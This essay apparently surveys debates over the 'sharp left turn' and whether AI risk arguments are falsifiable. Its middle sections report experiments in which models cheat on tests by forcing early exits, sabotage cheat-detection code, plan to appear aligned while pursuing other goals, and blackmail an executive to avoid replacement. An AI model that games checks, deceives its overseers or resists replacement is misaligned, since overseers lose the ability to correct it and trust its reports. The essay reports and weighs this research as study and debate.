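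The two theses conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Millidge and Pope discuss whether a preference can apply to new options, and it clearly can. Soares discusses whether the AI will still have that preference after repeatedly changing its ideas, methods and understanding of itself. Byrnes thinks the answer depends largely on supervision, because people who take part in each step can correct an AI's aims when something new comes up. He doubts that they will stay involved, since an AI that can run a company has to work out things its owners have not foreseen. He is mostly pessimistic, though unsure whether an AI's good motives would survive.

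*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, makes Soares's case without relying on evolution. Suppose a model has learned from a quirk in its training data that the answer to a problem with logarithms nearly always begins with a 2. Sooner or later it will use a wrong answer in a program for modelling a suspension bridge, and the program will fail. The model can then trace the error and stop assuming that answers begin with a 2. Now suppose that training meant to make the model kind has also given it a slight desire to make people dependent on it. When the model notices this desire, nothing in the outside world will show that it is a mistake, so whether the model keeps it depends on what else the model wants.

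This develops Bensinger's remark that reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. The essay accepts that developers can penalise bad conduct during training, but argues that they often reward the wrong thing. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of its reasoning on whether it should do ten million calculus problems, and would score slightly worse than a model that cared only about calculus. Training would therefore favour the model that cared only about calculus, even if its developers preferred the empathetic one.

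### What the hypothesis assumes about training

The sharp left turn rests on an assumption about where an AI's abilities come from, though it sounds path-independent because Soares doesn't mention any particular design. He makes the assumption clear in a second essay from 2022, in which an imaginary critic argues that every training step teaches an AI a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve, so the two should improve together. Soares replies that this holds only if all of the AI's progress comes from training. He expects much of it to come from elsewhere, just as most of what modern humans can do comes from their textbooks and culture, not their genes. In that case, gradient descent could not correct the AI's goals as quickly as its abilities grew.

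This assumption fits a brain-like AI much better than a hand-designed one, because a brain-like AI would go on learning from its own experience after its developers had stopped training it. In a hand-designed AI, the programmers write the goal down separately, and it can stay the same however much the AI learns. Such a machine might be catastrophic because its goal was wrong from the start, but it wouldn't become misaligned as it grew more capable.

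Language models have partly avoided the sequence in Soares's story, in which OpenMind aligns narrow systems that then become general. Real developers have trained models to predict text first and aligned them afterwards, so alignment training started with systems that already had many of the relevant concepts. Soares can say, however, that knowing a lot is not the kind of generality he means.

Reinforcement learning brings language models closer to his picture, because it rewards success and lets a model discover its own methods. One of Pope's readers suggested that very long chains of reasoning on hard problems now nearly meet Pope's conditions for a repeat of evolution. Another replied that developers can train on the content of the reasoning as well as the result, whereas evolution could not act directly on what an animal had learned. A network also begins each new problem with its knowledge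 of human values intact, while a newborn starts from nothing.

The sharp left turn hypothesis would best fit an agent that keeps a lasting memory, improves by writing notes to itself and gets little human feedback on those notes. How far the hypothesis applies to language models therefore depends on what share of their ability they gain outside supervised training. That share could grow without a change of architecture, so developers' approach so far neither rules out a sharp left turn nor makes one inevitable.

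### Experiments on how misbehaviour spreads

Experiments since 2025 have tested part of the hypothesis by changing a model's behavior in one area and checking whether its behavior changes in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 programming examples. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contain no discussion of ethics or AI.

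The resulting model behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It praised the idea that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% were. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

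Training on the same insecure code did not produce a broadly misaligned model when the user in the examples asked for the code for a computer security class. So the code alone wasn't enough, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. That model was misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

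These experimenters deliberately supplied bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, published in November 2025, came closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it reports success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where such cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training its scores got worse on all of their tests for other kinds of misalignment, which they had never rewarded.

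When asked to help write a program for detecting cheating, the model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, its private reasoning included plans to appear aligned while pursuing something else. Training on human feedback then made it behave well in ordinary chat, but it remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

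That last result is the closest these experiments come to what Soares predicts. The usual alignment technique worked in situations like those used in training and failed in others, where the model was just as capable. But the most effective remedy was simply to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75–90%, because cheating no longer implied that it was the sort of assistant that breaks rules.

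*Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, reports a similar weakness in the misalignment itself, since a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model's conduct. The paper also identifies a pattern of activity inside the network that was associated with morally bad characters in the training text and became stronger in the misaligned models. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, describes related work on "persona vectors", internal representations of traits such as maliciousness or flattery that researchers can monitor and turn up or down. Evans also warns that when a model is trained on another model's output, removing the visibly bad output may not be enough. An unwanted trait can survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggers it, or pass to one student model but not to another.

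These findings count against the idea that a model's good behaviour is secure once established. Training on a few thousand examples on a narrow subject undid much of OpenAI's alignment training. The findings also make accidental misalignment more plausible, since real training environments contain opportunities to cheat. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, training had reinforced complex cheating, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments.

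These experiments support Soares less than they may seem to. He predicts that alignment will fail because of a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, but here the models' behaviour changed because their training changed, without any such jump. He also expects the resulting AI to have goals with no particular relation to human ideas of good and evil, whereas these models behaved like villains from human stories, which fits Byrnes's account of imitation better. A network trained on a great deal of text about dishonest people apparently learns to associate dishonesty in one area with a dishonest character. If so, consistent good behaviour in training may also generalise widely, as Millidge and Pope would hope.

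The experiments also didn't test whether people can intervene, because the models couldn't resist when researchers found, studied and mostly reversed the misalignment. The results bear mainly on the claim that alignment techniques will fail, and they show only partial failure, under conditions the experimenters arranged.

### Whether anyone could see it coming

Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued in 2022 that researchers might be able to see a sharp left turn coming, because even a sudden change in what an AI does may have a gradual cause. They pointed to tasks on which larger language models seem to acquire an ability all at once. The improvement is often smooth when measured by the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of by how often it gets the answer right.

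A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, and the model has to get every one right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average penalty per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
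| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

A test that counts only correct answers would show almost no ability in the first model and a lot in the third. The training penalty, a negative logarithm, would also show the progress in between. Perez and Nanda proposed measuring dangerous tendencies the same way, for example by tracking the probability that successive models assign to a power-seeking answer before any of them is likely to choose it.

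Critics replied that a smooth curve doesn't show where the jump will come. One of them imagined measuring how likely a chimpanzee is to invent algebra. The probability would be tiny, and nobody could tell from it that a closely related species was about to do it. It is also unclear which text to score to predict whether a model could hide its abilities or tamper with the hardware it runs on.

Scores also depend on the prompt. On a logic test called Web of Lies, language models of every size scored about 50%, no better than chance, with the standard prompt. When the prompt led them to reason step by step, scores rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%. Flat scores across model sizes may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right prompt. Another participant suggested watching for a trend that rises steadily and then reverses, because a model that had learned to conceal a dangerous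 tendency might produce that pattern.

The usefulness of such warnings would depend on how capable AI is when a sharp left turn first happens. Adam Jermyn's *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* (2022) argues that a first turn near human level would be especially dangerous, because researchers would have had no chance to study deceptive AIs or use powerful AI research tools beforehand. If it happened first in a much weaker system, they could examine the failure while it was still harmless. Jermyn suggested putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failures, which is roughly what Anthropic did when it let a model learn to cheat.

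## The charge that these defences are unfalsifiable

Jermyn's suggestion assumes that a sharp left turn could happen in an AI too weak to do much harm. If it can happen only in a very powerful one, nobody can check the hypothesis before it matters. The hard-part-later defence has the same problem, because it is about AIs that don't exist yet. Critics conclude that such defences are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation anyone could obtain would count against them.

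### The charge in the 2025 essay

Barnett and colleagues make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with evidence behind it, and say it would be unreasonable to ask them to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. The book's thesis is about what present training methods will produce, so it should have some consequences for the systems those methods have already produced. If it has consequences only for superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They note that the chapter on why training goes wrong has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but cites almost no research on real models.

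Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor that AIs this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. When both happened, the two said their theory had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares were reinterpreting their old claims, or that the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything. They compare the method to theology because both use long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings to predict the end of the world.

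The essay also makes a complaint that is hard to reconcile with the charge of unfalsifiability. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would "most naturally predict" that people catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely or never happens. If the theory predicts this, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. Both complaints can't be fair to the same claim, but they could apply to different versions of it. A bold version predicts that today's AIs are already scheming, while a cautious version predicts that AIs will scheme only once it could succeed. S.K., a commenter who answered the essay line by line, defends the cautious version, pointing out that no known model could survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing.

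Collier instead finds the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because Yudkowsky and Soares include facts that support it and otherwise retreat to pure reason. A theory like that can be tested, but its supporters judge the results unfairly. She adds that the book considers five reasons why an AI might spare humanity, such as that people might make good pets, and gives replies that its authors could have given in 2008, and did. This isn't much of a fault, because whether a machine with strange goals would want pets doesn't depend on recent discoveries. Her criticism is stronger for the arguments about training, since nobody in 2008 had seen training on anything like the present scale.

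### Four faults with one name

People use "unfalsifiable" for several faults, some much worse than others. The worst is that no test is possible. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, gave an example in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another sacrifices his life to save a child. Popper thought Freud's psychoanalysis could explain both men equally easily, so neither man's behaviour could count against it. By contrast, Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and the astronomers who measured this during an eclipse in 1919 could have found that the prediction was wrong.

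Other theories predict a disaster, and only the disaster itself could test that prediction directly. Nobody can safely test the claim that a full-scale nuclear war would kill billions of people, and the theorist isn't to blame for that. But such theories usually have some consequences that can be checked earlier. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will be next week, even if she can't say what colour it is. Predictions about nuclear war draw on the observed effects of single bombs.

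A prediction can also be too vague to be proved wrong. "AIs will have strange drives" is true whether one answer in a million is odd or all of them are. Claims about what AI can do have a similar weakness. Yudkowsky implied in 2007 that an AI could earn money and charm people without a body. This now looks right, but a chatbot that charmed nobody would not have refuted it, because he didn't say which AI would do these things or when.

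Finally, supporters may protect a theory by adding assumptions after the event. Popper accused Marx's followers of this. He thought they had begun with testable predictions and, when these failed, reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. But adding an assumption is sometimes legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They used this assumption to work out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, but the planet they predicted didn't exist.

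Imre Lakatos built a general account on cases like these in his 1970 essay on research programmes. Scientists protect a "hard core" of beliefs by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if they only explain surprises after the fact. On this account, the core of the AI risk case is that a capable AI with unintended goals would take over. The surrounding assumptions concern the route to AI, the speed of progress and the reason the goals go wrong, and AI risk writers have changed each of them since 2008.

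### Was the hard-part-later defence invented afterwards?

Bostrom called the central idea of this defence the treacherous turn. He described it in *Superintelligence*, eight years before ChatGPT, so it was not invented to explain why chatbots are polite. He warned that developers might take a weak AI's good conduct as proof of safety.

The philosopher Peter Lipton explains in *Inference to the Best Explanation* why the date matters. A scientist who already knows a result is under some pressure to bend a theory to fit it. One who writes before the result is known can't do this, so readers who can't inspect every step have more reason to trust a successful prediction than an explanation made to fit. Barnett and colleagues' statement that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact" is too strong, because Bostrom allowed for good behaviour in advance. But he took little risk in doing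 so, since anyone who thinks that training works also expects good behaviour.

Defenders have added other assumptions more recently. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly talk from language models. They also suggest that what researchers learn from these models may become useless once AIs start rewriting themselves, or earlier if a new algorithm produces a different kind of AI. Each suggestion is reasonable, but together they would allow a defender to dismiss almost any reassuring result, unless he says in advance which results he would accept.

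It is also unclear when the hard part is supposed to begin. If understanding English is nearly as hard as controlling Earth's destiny, as Yudkowsky once agreed, machines that understood English should have been close to the danger point. Machines have understood it fairly well for several years, and defenders now place the danger point further on. They may be right, but Lakatos thought this kind of adjustment should lead to a new prediction.

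The most apt criticism of this defence is that its decisive test would come at the disaster itself. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point when they distinguish "before" from "after". But researchers can test one of the defence's implications earlier. If an AI behaves well only because it lacks the opportunity to take over, it should behave worse when it believes it has one. A defender would make the claim wholly untestable only by insisting that any AI that could take over and doesn't must be waiting for better odds.

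### A forecast without a date

Soares published the sharp left turn argument in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so it isn't an excuse made up afterwards either. Its main weakness is that he gives no date or level of ability at which the turn should happen. Another year of gradual progress therefore doesn't show that he was wrong, though everyone would know he was right if the turn happened.

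In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock studied what nearly three hundred experts said about their political forecasts. Those whose forecasts had failed often said that the event hadn't happened yet. Others said that they had almost been right, or that something unforeseeable had got in the way. These excuses are sometimes true, but Tetlock found them suspicious because experts whose forecasts had come true seldom wondered whether they had just been lucky.

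A forecaster can plead timing honestly by spreading the probability over time beforehand. Suppose someone gives the sharp left turn a 50% chance. If it is going to happen, he thinks it equally likely at each of five successive levels of AI ability. After three levels without it, two fifths of that half remain, and his credence should be

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

After all five levels have passed, the probability should be zero. A forecaster who instead moves all five levels forward each time one passes will stay at 50% forever. The numbers are invented, but the hypothesis is testable only if the forecaster keeps the levels fixed.

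Some versions of the hypothesis are also vague about what would count as a turn. Byrnes's version is easier to check because it defines the turn as the arrival of AI that can build up ideas by itself in any field. If such AIs arrive and keep the restraint that their developers trained into them, he will have been too pessimistic.

### Six misbehaviours and two readings

Yudkowsky and Soares do use evidence from existing models. The supplement on nice and obedient AIs lists six kinds of misbehaviour and attributes them to alien drives, which coincide with helpfulness in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human. Each reading has something in its favour:

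| Reported behaviour | What looks human about it | What looks alien about it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail, faked legal documents, tried to write self-spreading malware and left itself secret notes | People blackmail and forge when they feel threatened | The model had no body, family or income to protect |
| Several models chose to let a person die in a scenario that Anthropic constructed | People have killed to save themselves | By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the models faced only an update |
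| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks | Students and employees cheat | After apologising to one user, it cheated again in places that were harder to spot |
| Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler" | Hitler was a person, and antisemitism is a human prejudice | An instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims was apparently enough to cause it |
| ChatGPT flattered its users after an update | Flattery is a common way to please people | It flattered them in spite of its developers' written rules |
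| Chatbots encouraged delusions in vulnerable users | Cult leaders and false friends do this | The same models will explain, if asked, that it is harmful |

S.K. supplied the point about Grok's instruction, which came from its own developer and wasn't an attempt by a user to trick it.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Barnett and colleagues describe the behaviour, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what produces it, remarking that a language model playing a grizzled sea captain doesn't turn into one. A network that has learned to write from human text would probably express any drive in human terms, so human-looking misbehaviour is likely on both readings and does little to decide between them.

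Not every success on the list belongs to AI risk writers in particular. A commenter under a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to crediting these writers with predicting that AIs would cheat for reward, because reinforcement learning researchers already knew about it. In a 1998 paper, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal was rewarded for approaching it but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

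### The blackmail experiment

The most detailed evidence concerns blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models from several companies. Each model played "Alex", an AI that oversaw email at a fictional firm and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the firm was adopting a more global strategy, and that an executive, Kyle, planned to replace it that day with a system that shared the new aims. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

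The researchers removed the honest alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The instructions didn't mention blackmail. The researchers ran the scenario a hundred times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick didn't use it at first, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

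The researchers also varied the motive. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could produce harmful behaviour alone, but when they removed both, no model misbehaved. So the models did not do harm for its own sake, and the results fit the claim that survival and leverage are useful for many goals. They don't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers had set up the tests so that the models had to choose between harm and failure, and in 2025 they knew of no such case outside a simulation.

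In another version they asked Claude to first judge whether the situation was real. Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. The hard-part-later defence implies something like this, so the result counts modestly in its favour. But the models tried to blackmail an executive who could have reported them, at a time when no AI could have got away with much, so they were hardly waiting for an opportunity to win.

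A later study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributed the behaviour to a cause that neither side had emphasised. It concluded that the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted largely of ordinary chat, which prepared them poorly for acting as agents with tools. In that role, a model fell back on what it had learned from text prediction, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

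The researchers then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. Misbehaviour fell, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories and of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company now believes the original cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

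This explanation supports the critics' view of where the behaviour came from, since people wrote the text. It also makes it harder to claim that the experiment confirmed a prediction. AI risk writers argued long before language models that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off, and models have now done so in tests. But the models had very likely been trained on that argument, along with a great deal of fiction based on the same idea. If the prediction helped to cause the behaviour, the behaviour is weaker evidence for the theory behind the prediction.

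The study also gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. A model that was well behaved in conversation acted like a villain when it got tools and an unfamiliar setting, and changing its name made its behavior worse. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another supplement, they say that what matters is the machinery that chooses which "mask" a model wears, not how good any one mask is. Anthropic's safety training had improved one character without ensuring that the model would always play it.

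### What would separate the readings

An observation can separate the two readings only if it is more likely under one than the other. Behaviour that no human or fictional character would show might qualify. S.K. mentions GPT-4o's obsession with spirals and the "spiritual bliss" into which Claude models drift, and thinks nobody has explained either. But people have written plenty of mystical prose about spirals, so imitation could be the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. This resembles old parables about wishes gone wrong more than it resembles human malice, though a very anxious parent might do something similar.

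A better test would let models pursue what they rate highly and see whether people value the result. People should at least recognise the appeal if the models' drives are human, whereas models with alien drives should increasingly prefer things that people find worthless. In a small example of the second outcome, cited by Yudkowsky and Soares, a researcher found that GPT-5 wrote prose full of tortured metaphors that other language models judged to be very good. This concerns literary taste, not morals, but the alien reading predicts this kind of divergence and the human reading doesn't.

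The two sides also disagree about jailbreaks, inputs that users design to make a model break its rules. Some are bizarre text that no person would respond to in the same way. Barnett and colleagues think these show little about superintelligence, because they see no reason to expect that anyone would choose a superintelligence's inputs to mislead it. But an AI that searches very hard for the outcomes it likes best would be looking for extreme cases, and might find errors in its own preferences much as a user finds a jailbreak. Models' responses to extreme inputs are therefore relevant, at least for AIs that search this hard.

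Researchers could also test suspected causes by removing them. If a model trained without any stories or essays about dangerous AI still blackmailed people, imitating fictional machines could not be the main explanation. Misbehaviour that looked less human as reinforcement learning took up more of training would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

The dispute matters less than either side suggests. Another commenter under the repost called alien preferences a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons. Barnett and colleagues think that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would morally similar AIs. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence. S.K. answers that human drives didn't stop Germans from supporting the Nazis.

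Alien drives needn't be fatal either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that strange motives would be a problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but argues that developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error. It also doubts that the motives would be very strange, since models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early.

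Whether their drives were human or alien, the AIs did things that their developers hadn't intended, so the six cases support the premise that training does not *reliably* produce the intended goals. They don't support the stronger claim that training almost *never* does so, because that depends on how common such behaviour is and on what models would do with more power.

Collier's complaint has some merit, however. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss cases in which Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful. They consider this weak evidence of good values because, as they rightly say, many imperfect substitutes for good values would produce the same resistance. But many things other than a drive for self-preservation would produce blackmail in a story about blackmail, so they should discount their favourite example for the same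 reason.

Defenders of the risk arguments can still give bad behaviour more weight than good, because bad behaviour occurs despite the training. But that doesn't explain why they should give so little weight to resistance to becoming harmful, which the models also showed under pressure.

### Replies to the charge

An untestable claim can still be true. Popper accepted this, because he used falsifiability to separate science from non-science, not truth from falsehood. The idea that matter consists of atoms was correct, though nobody could test it for more than two thousand years. But an ancient Greek philosopher who was 99% sure of it would have been lucky rather than well informed. Great confidence in an untestable claim should therefore arouse suspicion.

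Defenders say their confidence comes from the premises. One commenter called it silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence. He added that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behaviour, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial. Mathematicians do learn new things without making new observations, but the AI risk argument isn't pure mathematics, since at least the premise about training is a claim about what certain physical processes do.

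Barnett and colleagues accept that indirect support would be enough, so this reply contradicts them less than it seems to. The question is how much support each premise has. People can investigate most premises separately, by checking whether AI keeps improving, whether different goals lead models to seek power, and whether training produces what developers wanted.

Testing the premises separately also makes it harder to be nearly certain of the conclusion. If someone gives each of the five premises a probability of 90% and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To reach 95%, each premise needs a probability of about 99%. Some defenders reply that there are several routes to catastrophe, so the case doesn't depend on one chain of premises. That would raise the overall probability, but each route needs its own evidence.

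Another defender argues that a theory is only falsifiable relative to a rival. If optimists also expect capable AI agents that mostly behave well until late in the process, the two theories make the same predictions for now, so those predictions can't count against one and in favour of the other. He also thinks AI risk writers deserve credit relative to the many people who once called powerful AI a fantasy. This is fair, but the credit is for taking AI seriously, which the optimists who now dispute those writers' conclusions about alignment also do.

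The demand for falsifiability therefore also applies to the optimists' claim that developers will make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear. If a year passes without a serious incident, optimists can say that AI is already fairly safe. If there is an incident and developers repair the damage, optimists can say that the method is working. An optimist who counts both outcomes as successes is doing what Popper accused psychoanalysts of doing, which was to count opposite outcomes as support for the same theory. Only a catastrophe that nobody could repair would plainly refute this version of the claim.

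Individual optimists have made more specific claims that could prove wrong. Barnett offered a bet on how well models would come to judge outcomes, and Pope named 88 combinations of techniques and advances in which he expected no catastrophic interference. Barnett and colleagues also say that the most plausible dangers are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating for reward. A serious harm of an entirely new kind would count against that claim.

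### Observations that could move both sides

None of the main claims in the dispute has to wait for superintelligence. The observations below could not settle them, but each should move someone who holds the claim:

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *Risk writers:* training almost never produces the intended goals | Models that pass every known test still pursue other goals in new settings, and researchers can find those goals inside the network | Agents with real responsibilities and little supervision act as intended for years, and good tools for reading networks find nothing hidden |
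| *Risk writers:* good behaviour lasts only until an AI has a real opportunity | Conduct gets worse the more a model believes that it could succeed unobserved | Conduct stays the same whatever a model believes about being observed |
| *Risk writers:* a sharp left turn is coming | An AI that learns by itself becomes capable in many fields and loses its trained restraint | Several such AIs appear and keep their restraint |
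| *Risk writers:* AIs have alien drives | Models free to pursue what they rate highest choose things that people find worthless | They choose things that people also value |
| *Optimists:* fixing problems as they appear will be enough | A fix for one failure also prevents failures that nobody trained against | Fixes work only on the failures they target, while incidents become more serious |
| *Optimists:* learning from human text makes AIs roughly decent | Decency survives long reinforcement learning on results | Decency declines as such training grows |

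For these tests to be fair, both sides would have to say beforehand how large an effect they expect. Otherwise, if a model behaves slightly worse when unobserved, both will say the result supports their view.

Research on the blackmail problem bears on the optimists' claim about fixing problems. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on some ten thousand examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%. Anthropic took the first general approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, training it on situations that resemble the test. The model then hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on, so the fix worked mainly on the failure it targeted.

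In a more successful method, the researchers trained a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing moral dilemmas in which the AI itself faced no temptation. This reduced misbehaviour in the test as much as the best direct training had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The fix carried over to situations that its training hadn't covered, as the optimists would predict.

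According to heise online, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on Anthropic's tests for this kind of misbehaviour. But an Anthropic follow-up found simulated agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human go-between. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025, and the training data of later models may include descriptions of it.
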